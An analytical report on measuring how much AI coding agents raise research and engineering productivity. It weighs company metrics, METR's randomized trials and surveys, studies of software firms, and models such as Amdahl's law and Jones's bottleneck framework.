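OpenAI's published code series is harder to interpret than Anthropic's. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that code per active contributor, across the whole company, is several times its pre-2025 level. This average excludes anyone who contributed no code. If agents make it easy for managers and other occasional programmers to contribute a little, counting them lowers the average even though the company is producing more code. Anthropic divides by engineers, so the two companies' figures measure different things.

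The Free Press Journal also mentions a 124-fold rise in "output" for the typical research employee since December. The figure appears in a passage about using agents, so it almost certainly refers to the text that agents generate, which AI companies count in tokens, or fragments of words. A 124-fold rise in that text does not mean an equal rise in research.

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research output than lines of code. OpenAI has tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and August 2026 was the highest month so far. OpenAI notes that the rise is correlated with the adoption of Codex, its coding agent, but that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. The added computing power could have let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

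OpenAI's measure could understate the growth in total experiments because it divides by the number of active experimenters, which can also grow. Suppose five of a team's ten researchers run four experiments each in a month, for a total of 20. Agents then make it easier to start a training run, so the original five run six each and the other five run two each. The total doubles to 40, but the number per active experimenter is still four. The measure could also overstate the growth in useful research, because it counts a small test that confirms what everyone expected as much as one that changes the team's plans. The size of experiments may also have changed in the record month, when new security restrictions on OpenAI's Astra model led researchers to move much of its computing power to other models.

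OpenAI's researchers posted fewer requests for help on a main internal support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that took up the difference. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents appear to have taken over some of this work, saving time both for researchers with a problem and for the colleagues who used to solve it. The number of help requests may be among OpenAI's more informative counts, because generating more text or code would not easily lower it. But it doesn't measure how many hours anyone saved.

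OpenAI also classified its coding agents' tokens by type of work. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and grew further. Technical help and monitoring training runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the tokens. Token counts don't measure the importance of each kind of work, since a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence and the project's code may take thousands of lines.

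OpenAI reported in November that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly from new hires and partly from existing researchers who switched to this work. Any change in the average researcher's activity over 2026 therefore reflects both better agents and a change in what researchers were working on.

### Does any series support an exponential fit?

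Anthropic's code series is the longest, running from the second quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2026. The first 15 of its 21 quarters are flat, so a single exponential curve would fit the whole series badly. Only the last six show growth, and Anthropic describes the slope as steepening partway through. Fitting separate curves before and after the steepening leaves about four points for 2025 and two for 2026, and an exponential curve will pass exactly through any two rising points.

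Kwa's estimates for the last three quarters are 2.5, 5.8 and 8 times the old level. An exponential curve through the first and last estimates would put the middle quarter at 4.5, while a straight line would put it at 5.3, closer to the estimate of 5.8. By the third quarter of 2026, the two projections are already far apart, at 14.3 times the old level for the exponential and 10.8 for the line. Three points can't establish that growth is linear, but they don't support the claim that it is exponential.

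The case for exponential growth is better for OpenAI's use of agents. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, Emberson valued researchers' agent use at API prices, the rates that outside customers pay. He fitted curves that allow the growth rate to change at some date, called breakpoint fits, and found that usage had recently been doubling about every month. The 124-fold rise that the Free Press Journal reported between December and mid-August implies a similar rate, with usage doubling about every five weeks. Agent running time grew a little more slowly, but it also doubled within weeks.

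All three measures describe how much machine effort OpenAI puts into research, and they cover less than a year. They can't keep growing at this rate for long. If running time kept doubling every month and a half, each researcher would need nearly 500 agents running day and night by October 2027. Slower growth in agent use wouldn't necessarily slow the growth in useful output, since people might stop giving agents low-value tasks, or better agents might need less time per task.

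The remaining series are even less suitable. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI and the company's automation index can't exceed 100%, and the public figures for the index cover only two dates. OpenAI's count of experiments goes back to January 2025, but a record high in August fits any of the growth patterns described earlier, and growth in computing power would have raised the count anyway.

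Activity counts do have the advantage of being available immediately. A company can count merged code every day, months before it knows whether the code helped. In a note proposing a new measure of what agents contribute to research, METR (2026) points out that new models' scores lag behind research gains, because a gain shows up only once a model has the resulting abilities.

### Records published since October

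The most important recent disclosures are about how fast models improve, and they add little to the public record of what each engineer produces. METR's review of Anthropic is the only one in which outsiders examined a company's internal evidence in depth. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and that, according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. The public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

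Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster. If other companies reason the same way, they are least likely to publish the records that would best explain how agents raise research output. McCandlish promised that, in the following weeks, Anthropic would release its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

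OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, and proposed that developers use it to compare their models. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Perplexity captures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and differences in how models divide text into tokens can distort comparisons. The series is much longer than any of OpenAI's records of agent use, but it doesn't include the number of researchers, so it can't show whether each one got more done.

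## How much faster are people with AI when this is tested or surveyed?

Company records show what people produced with AI, but not what the same people would have produced without it. Researchers have tried to estimate the difference by taking AI away from people for randomly chosen tasks, or by asking them to imagine working without it. The experiments have found small gains or none, while typical answers in the surveys range from 1.4x to 12x.

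### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known experiment is a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025 (Becker et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced open-source developers described the tasks they intended to do, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long every task took. If they had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it on the tasks that suited it best, and any difference in time could have come from the tasks instead of the AI.

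Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, according to a later update from METR (2026). The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, an uplift of 0.84x.

According to Dubach (2026), the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, which would have meant taking about 80 minutes instead of those 119. METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. The gap of about 40 percentage points has therefore become the standard reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity.

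The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because coding agents spread among open-source developers during 2025 and the models behind them improved. Even at the time, METR (2025) worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. METR had recently published research showing that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

### The follow-up trial

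In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. METR again chose at random which tasks the developers could use AI for. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

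METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the study.

Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

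Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each with or without AI, and one takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. If the developer keeps that task out of a trial, the trial will find no gain, even though AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, an uplift of 1.2x. If three of the ten tasks were like that and the developer kept them all out, the trial would still find no gain, but AI would cut the total from 130 hours to 76, an uplift of 1.7x.

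Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they had worked on something else while an agent ran. Some said the finished code was different when they used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation it had, so the times with and without AI were not always for equivalent work.

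METR thinks the missing people and tasks were a minority, which limits the error. Based on interviews and surveys, it believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering other study designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay.

METR expects the problem to get worse as agents improve. The more developers gain from AI, the less likely they are to join a trial that may require them to work without it, or to submit the tasks best suited to AI. A series of trials like this one could therefore show uplift levelling off when it was still rising.

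### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give anything up. METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about value in three ways, so its median gain is a range, from 1.4x to 2x. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI.

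METR intended the months and fraction questions to have matching answers, so someone who would have needed two months should also say that they would have produced half the value in one. The answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the question about copies to give higher numbers, because splitting one person's work among several people is inefficient, but it did not clearly find this. The spread from 1.4x to 2x therefore partly reflects people's difficulty with the questions.

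The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who had thought a lot about AI, or held unusual views about it, may have been more likely to finish a long survey. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample, so the median answer may be far from that of engineers at AI companies.

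METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed and lowered their answers to allow for it. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less in their jobs.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions, and could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of them. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

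### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has asked similar questions of its own staff, who have early access to its models and often use them all day. It published one survey in early 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a mean of 152% (about 2.5x) and a median of 100% (2x).

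METR notes that fewer than 20 people took part. In a group of 16, a single answer of 700% would contribute 44 percentage points to the mean of 152%, so the median is the better guide. Anthropic described the results as more modest than those of its earlier surveys, which focused on unusually heavy users.

The March 2026 poll, which had a median of 4x, was larger, with 130 respondents. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what it would have been without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

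The condition about projects excludes work that people took on only because AI had made it easy, but not low-value tasks within an ordinary project. The comparison is also hard to make from memory. An employee who hasn't written code for five months has to guess how fast they would be without AI, and may be out of practice.

Anthropic thinks 4x is somewhat too high, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or exactly what the question meant, and because METR has found that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

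METR's trial gives only a rough idea of how large a correction to make. The developers believed they had an uplift of about 1.25x, but the measured figure was 0.84x. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same amount, about 0.4, the true median would be 3.6x, or 2.7x if they overstated it by the same factor, about 1.5. METR considers it plausible that such errors are multiplicative, which favours the lower figure. But nobody knows whether the errors of 16 open-source developers in early 2025 are any guide to those of Anthropic's researchers a year later.

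Another Anthropic survey asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. METR reports that four thought it could. This is compatible with a median uplift of 4x, since a model can greatly increase the output of the person directing it even if it can't replace an entry-level researcher.

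The estimate of around 12x from METR's later investigation of Anthropic covers only staff who used the company's most capable internal model. That group may include more enthusiastic users than the March poll did.

### Why one person can have several uplifts

Even someone with a perfect memory could answer these questions in several ways. For example, before AI, a researcher might have spent ten hours of her 40-hour week on tasks that AI now lets her do four times as fast, and the other 30 on tasks that AI doesn't affect. A quarter of the week is a realistic share for coding, which Dubach puts at 25% to 35% of software development.

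With AI, the ten hours shrink to 2.5, so she can finish her old week's work in 32.5 hours. If she spends the 7.5 hours she saves on the same mix of tasks, her gain is 40 / 32.5, or 1.23x. If AI did the affected tasks instantly, the gain would be only 1.33x.

She may instead spend the 7.5 hours she saves on more of the tasks that AI speeds up. In that time she can do what would have taken 30 hours by hand, so her whole week's work would have taken 70 hours without AI. But she had left this extra work undone because it was less useful. If each of those 30 hours is worth half an hour of her old work, the week is worth 55 hours of her old work.

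| What she compares | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the tasks that AI speeds up | 10 / 2.5 | 4x |
| Time to do everything she does now | 70 / 40 | 1.75x |
| Value of everything she does now | 55 / 40 | 1.38x |
| Time to do everything she did before AI | 40 / 32.5 | 1.23x |

All four figures are correct, though they differ more than threefold. Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. People buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so the measured rate depends on whether economists price the old shopping list or the new one. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents tend to use the equivalent of the new list, by estimating how long everything they now do would have taken without AI.

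METR gives an example of how large the distortion can be. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week is unchanged, the uplift measured by time saved is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. That is close to the median in Anthropic's poll, although the academic has gained only a website and has four fewer hours for other work.

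Records of what people did with AI can have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff were about 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. These factors correspond to the first row of the table, and the analysis treats them as a soft upper limit on each person's uplift. It also suggests that people who ran more agents at once may have saved more time.

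METR's trials come closer to a fixed list of tasks, because developers chose each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. But they knew they might be able to, and some said agents had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted. METR therefore thinks its trials probably measured a mix of tasks somewhere between the old list and the new one.

Measured uplift also depends on who is included. In METR's survey, people who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains, as did users of Claude Code and Codex. If half of a company's staff are heavy users with an uplift of 5x and the other half have an uplift of 1.5x, a survey of heavy users would give 5x and a survey of everyone would give an average of 3.25x. A company that surveyed only heavy users one year and everyone the next could report a fall in uplift even if every employee's uplift had risen.

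### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI tried to avoid these difficulties by asking its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In the survey, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The survey had 101 respondents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

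The answer about headcount implies that a team of six with agents would be as well off as a team of ten without them. If everyone contributes equally, each person with agents is worth 1.67 people without them. By the same reasoning, a 4x uplift would justify giving up 75% of the team, and a 12x uplift about 92%. OpenAI's researchers therefore seem to value agents much less than the estimates from Anthropic would suggest, although they were using different models and answering a different question.

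To convert the answer about computing power into an uplift, we need to know how much research depends on computing power. If we use Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and assume computing power has the remaining 0.45, a 30% cut in computing power slows research by about 15%. An uplift of 1.34x would make up for that. The two questions therefore imply different uplifts for the same staff. Both would imply 1.67x if the exponent for computing power were about 0.8, so researchers may think computing power matters more than this formula assumes. They may also not have thought about the two trades consistently.

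The answers show that researchers consider agents more than a convenience, since few people would give up 40% of their team for a convenience. But nobody actually had to give anything up. Losing 40% of a team could also reduce its output by less than 40%, because the least productive members might go first and a smaller team spends less time on coordination. In that case, 1.67x is too high.

Habit could also inflate the answers. A team that has organised its work around agents would have to reorganise if it lost them, and for three months it might do worse than if it had never adopted them. The trade would then reflect that disruption as well as the ordinary benefit of having agents. OpenAI has published answers from only one survey, so they don't show how fast that benefit is growing.

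METR's survey asked participants how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer came to 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit when workers produce more. OpenAI's question is better in this respect, because both the agents and the things its staff would trade for them contribute to the same team's research. METR's 29% figure also relies on salaries estimated by Claude Opus 4.6, and some people said they would give up more than their estimated salary.

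### Do the results form a trend?

The next table converts the main results to uplifts, with confidence intervals for the trials.

| Study | People | Basis | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial, February–June 2025 | 16 developers | Recorded time per task | 0.84x (0.72x–0.98x) |
| METR follow-up, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | Recorded time per task | 1.22x (0.92x–1.61x) |
| METR follow-up, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | Recorded time per task | 1.04x (0.92x–1.18x) |
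| Claude Opus 4.6 survey, early 2026 | Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff | Estimated productivity | 2x |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Estimated output on similar projects | 4x |
| METR survey, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Estimated value | 1.4x–2x |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Users of its most capable internal model | Estimated productivity | About 12x |
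| OpenAI survey, published November 2026 | 101 research staff | Headcount they would trade | 1.67x (implied) |

The three Anthropic figures rise from 2x to 4x to 12x in well under a year, but they are not reliable evidence of exponential growth because the surveys differed. In the month or two between the first two figures, Anthropic changed the question and the number of respondents as well as the model. The 12x comes from people who had access to a particular internal model. Some of the rise is probably real, since the models improved, but we can't tell from the surveys how much.

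Comparing the developers who took part in both METR trials keeps more things the same. Average uplift was 0.84x in the first trial, and an estimated 1.22x in the second for the developers who returned. The groups are not identical, because the first average includes six people who didn't return. The withheld tasks probably lowered the second figure, which makes it more likely that uplift really rose, but the wide interval leaves the size of the rise very uncertain.

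METR also asked its survey respondents the same question about three dates. The median respondent remembered an uplift in value of 1.3x in March 2025, estimated 2x in March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. These answers imply growth of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, both far below the 3.6-fold yearly growth that results from combining the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index with engineers' estimates of its effect. The gain above 1x more than tripled in the first year, but respondents expected it to grow by only half in the second.

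The 1.3x uplift that survey respondents remembered for 2025 may be wrong. METR notes that developers in its first trial believed their uplift was close to that, but measurements showed that AI slowed them down. If respondents also overestimated their uplift in 2025 but judged 2026 correctly, uplift grew faster than their answers imply. The 2.5x prediction is even weaker evidence of a slowdown, since people who use AI at work may have little idea how much the next year's models will help them.

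The studies therefore suggest that uplift rose between early 2025 and 2026, but they don't provide a doubling time or show whether growth was exponential. METR would like to survey the same participants again, which would at least show whether those who predicted 2.5x for March 2027 report it then.

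## Does more code lead to more finished work?

Many software companies use the same coding agents as AI companies, and researchers can follow the software companies' code much further, sometimes into the version customers use. When a developer finishes a task, she submits her saved changes, called commits, as a pull request for colleagues to review. Once a reviewer approves them, the developer merges the changes into the shared codebase, and the company later includes them in a release. If agents speed up only the writing of code, the extra code may wait for review or reach customers who have no use for it.

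*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed about 300 million work events at 718 firms, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. The paper compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. This comparison is fair if the two groups would have changed similarly had neither adopted AI.

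*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who work on public GitHub projects. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to be using AI at the time might have been using it privately.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year.

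| Study | Lines of code | Pull requests | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, agents | 1.3x | 1.23x | No significant rise in completed tasks or projects |
| Demirer and colleagues, all AI tools combined | 17.3x | 2.5x | 1.5x as many projects worked on, 1.3x as many releases |
| He and colleagues, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.4x | 2.1x | No data |

The estimates differ in size partly because the studies use different methods. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that adopted agents, including people who never used them. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change, so an occasional programmer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Less active developers also gained more.

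### What reached users

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as complete in their tracking systems. A task counts as complete only when its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Tasks might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average.

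Among the GitHub developers, the gain shrank at almost every stage. Commits rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take a long time to discover them, and the data don't show which.

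Releases are a rough measure, since a release may contain one fix or fifty. Quartz (2026) also points out that code can ship weeks or months after someone writes it. Demirer and colleagues tracked developers for about 30 weeks after adoption, so part of the gap between code and releases may close later.

### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

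The company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem but still processed the extra code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise was common to everyone at the company, so He and colleagues compared developers with others there in the same months and estimated that AI had raised output 1.46-fold. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

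The developers do not seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests they merged fell from 91% to 85%, but the share that undid earlier changes didn't rise.

People read a smaller share of the code as the number of pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers grew by only half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Many of the human reviews were approvals without comments. Reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests before the rise and 21% after it. For the average developer, that is a change from about eight of 21 pull requests a month to about nine of 44. The amount of careful human review per developer therefore hardly changed, and almost none of the additional pull requests received it.

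These results are compatible with the smaller gains in the other two studies, which also found more pull requests. He and colleagues had no data on completed tasks or releases, so they can't say whether the company finished twice as much useful work. Their study adds evidence that review doesn't set a fixed limit on merging, because a company can merge more code if its staff read less of it. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features, but nobody knows how many of them repaired mistakes in AI-written code. Reading less of the code may also let through problems that make it hard to maintain, and these could take longer than the study to show up.

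### How similar are AI companies?

AI companies also have shared codebases and human reviewers, but several differences should help them turn code into finished work. Their code is fairly new. At the company with the doubling target, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. AI companies' staff can also use new models before anyone else, whereas most of the evidence from software firms predates the strongest models of 2026. A research tool doesn't need to win customers, since it's useful as soon as a colleague can run it. A researcher also may not need approval for a script she will run once and delete.

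Other differences make it harder for AI companies to turn code into finished work. After engineers merge the code for an experiment, they still need computing power to run it, and someone has to judge what the result means. Checking may also matter more, because users often complain about a bug in a product, while a bug in an experiment can produce a believable false result that misdirects months of work. The studies of software firms are therefore good evidence that gains shrink between writing code and finishing work, but not of how much they shrink at an AI company.

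### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, the limit that Anthropic acknowledges in its own forecast, comes from computer science, where it gives the effect of one faster component on a whole system. To apply it to a person's work, call the time that a project takes without AI one unit, and let AI speed up a share p of the work by a factor s. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/s. The person's output therefore rises by

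U = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 80 hours of a 100-hour project tenfold, those 80 hours become eight, the other 20 stay the same, and the project takes 28 hours, a gain of 3.6x. If AI speeds up the same work a hundredfold, the project takes 20.8 hours, a gain of 4.8x. Even if AI did that work instantly, the other 20 hours would limit the gain to 5x.

The GitHub results fit this formula reasonably well. Commits rose 2.8-fold and releases rose 1.3-fold. If AI made 36% of a developer's work 2.8 times as fast, her finished output would also rise 1.3-fold. That 36% is just above Dubach's estimate of coding's share of software development. The match is only suggestive, because making 2.8 times as many commits isn't the same as working 2.8 times as fast.

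Only human time counts when measuring output per person. The 28 hours include the time someone spends instructing an agent and checking its work, but not the time the agent spends working overnight.

For output to double, the human time per project has to halve. At first, faster AI can achieve this by speeding up the tasks it already does. In the 100-hour project, that stops working at 5x. Beyond that, the other 20 hours must shrink, to at most ten hours for 10x and five for 20x. More generally, an uplift of U is possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up takes no more than 1/U of the project's original time, so each doubling of output halves that limit. The next table starts from the 4x in Anthropic's March 2026 poll and assumes a doubling every six months.

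| Date | Uplift | Most hours that AI can leave untouched in a 160-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 4x | 40 |
| September 2026 | 8x | 20 |
| March 2027 | 16x | 10 |
| September 2027 | 32x | 5 |
| March 2028 | 64x | 2.5 |

These hours are per project, not per working day. In 2028 a researcher could still spend all day on tasks that AI can't help with, as long as they took no more than two and a half hours per project.

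The software company with the doubling target came close to meeting this condition for review. Its pull requests per developer doubled, and the share with a written human comment nearly halved. If people write no more reviews than they do now, the next doubling would reduce that share to about 10%, and the one after to about 5%.

### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, drops this assumption in a model of how much progress a research budget buys. Three things determine how much AI helps:

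- the share of research tasks that AI and other machines perform
- how productive they are at those tasks
- the strength of bottlenecks, which Jones represents by a number θ

If θ is 1, there are no bottlenecks, because doing more of one task fully makes up for doing less of another. If θ is below zero, every task is essential, and the lower θ is, the more the scarcest tasks hold back the rest. Jones mostly uses −1, the typical value in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at differences between the people on a team, so it may not be a good guide to what happens when machines improve.

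The model gives an upper limit on how much AI can speed up progress. If machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, and people are left with a fraction ρ of their current tasks, progress speeds up by

G = [ρ × (1 − k)]^((1 − θ)/θ)

Here k is the initial share of research spending that goes to machines, which Jones usually sets at one-third. In their study of GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. This gives another value for θ, −3, and means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. They assume that developers don't move time between stages.

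| Share of people's current tasks that AI takes over | Limit with θ = −1 | Limit with θ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25x | 1.7x |
| 25% | 4x | 2.5x |
| 50% | 9x | 4.3x |
| 90% | 225x | 37x |

Even infinitely productive machines would little more than double the speed of progress if they took over no new tasks. Jones concludes that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In his own field, economics, a computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation for a large statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field's progress hasn't sped up nearly as much.

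The halving condition is less strict in this model because abundant machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, which Amdahl's law doesn't allow. The limit doubles each time people's share of the tasks falls by 29% if θ is −1, or by 41% if θ is −3. But that share still has to fall by a constant percentage with every doubling, so exponential growth continues only as long as AI keeps taking over new kinds of work.

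Jones measures progress per dollar, not per person. If a laboratory spent more on AI and employed fewer researchers, output per researcher would rise faster than the table suggests.

He expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and smaller ones where experiments make up much of the work, such as drug development. AI research has features of both, since most of it is software but researchers depend on experiments to find out what works.

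### Can bottlenecks move?

All of these limits depend on some tasks staying slow, and companies have a strong incentive to speed those tasks up. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers who studied GitHub expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks they found.

Review is the clearest example. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer helps. The test doesn't show that it could replace human reviewers, because it didn't measure how often Claude misses bugs that people catch.

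Catching a third of the bugs also isn't enough to offset such fast growth in code. If engineers merge eight times as much code with as many serious bugs per line as before, and the reviewer stops a third of them, the company would have more than five times as many incidents. To keep incidents at the old level, the reviewer would have to stop seven out of eight, and each further doubling of code would halve the share it could let through. Code with fewer bugs would also help, and Anthropic expects that within a year Claude will write better code than its engineers.

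Companies can also reorganise their work. At the company with the doubling target, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, but it was about 50% above the old level after three months and double it after nine. Managers who had written little code began to contribute more. The study by He and colleagues compares this with the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had changed how they worked and trained their staff. If the comparison is right, short studies underestimate what agents can do.

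It is less clear whether reorganisation can produce repeated doublings. Models improved during the same months, so He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of practice. Their data end in April 2026, too early to show whether the gains level off. The company's spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose about 12-fold between July 2025 and April 2026. Monthly spending per developer rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

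People can also get around a bottleneck by switching to projects that need less of their time, like the 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic. Say a researcher becomes five times as fast on her usual projects and 20 times as fast on a new kind that used to take just as long. She can now finish four of the new projects in the time one usual project takes, so switching is worthwhile only if each is worth more than a quarter of a usual project. The 800 fixes may well have been worth that much, since they nearly eliminated one class of errors, but many of the new apps that hardly anyone used would not be.

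## Can computing power, budgets and safety rules accommodate further growth?

The software company whose developers doubled their output also spent far more on Claude Code for each of them. AI companies are doing the same on a larger scale, so part of their researchers' extra output comes from having more computing power. A researcher who goes from four agents to eight may finish more work even if the agents are no better than before. But more agents need more chips, electricity and money, and any of these can run short while the agents are still improving.

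### Better tools or more computing power

Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighting each by its share of research spending. The weights are right only if companies divide their budgets well, so that the last dollar spent on chips adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. Applied to a single researcher, with a term for better tools, the same reasoning gives

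growth factor of output per researcher = Q × k^s

Here k is the factor by which computing power per researcher has risen, s is computing power's share of spending, and Q is the gain from better tools.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which would make s about two-thirds. Suppose output per researcher triples in a year while computing power per researcher doubles. The extra computing power accounts for a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, so better tools account for a factor of about 1.9 rather than the full 3.

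The same paper cites estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If a company's chips grew as fast as the total stock, its computing power per person would grow 1.1- to 1.65-fold a year. That alone would raise output per person by 7% to 40% a year. If the company stopped hiring while its chips still grew 3.3-fold, output per person would rise 2.2-fold in a year without any better tools, even though the company would do less research in total than if it had kept hiring.

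### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has published what its researchers' use of agents would cost a customer at list prices. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | $600 | $7,000 | 12 |
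| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | 7 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 10 |

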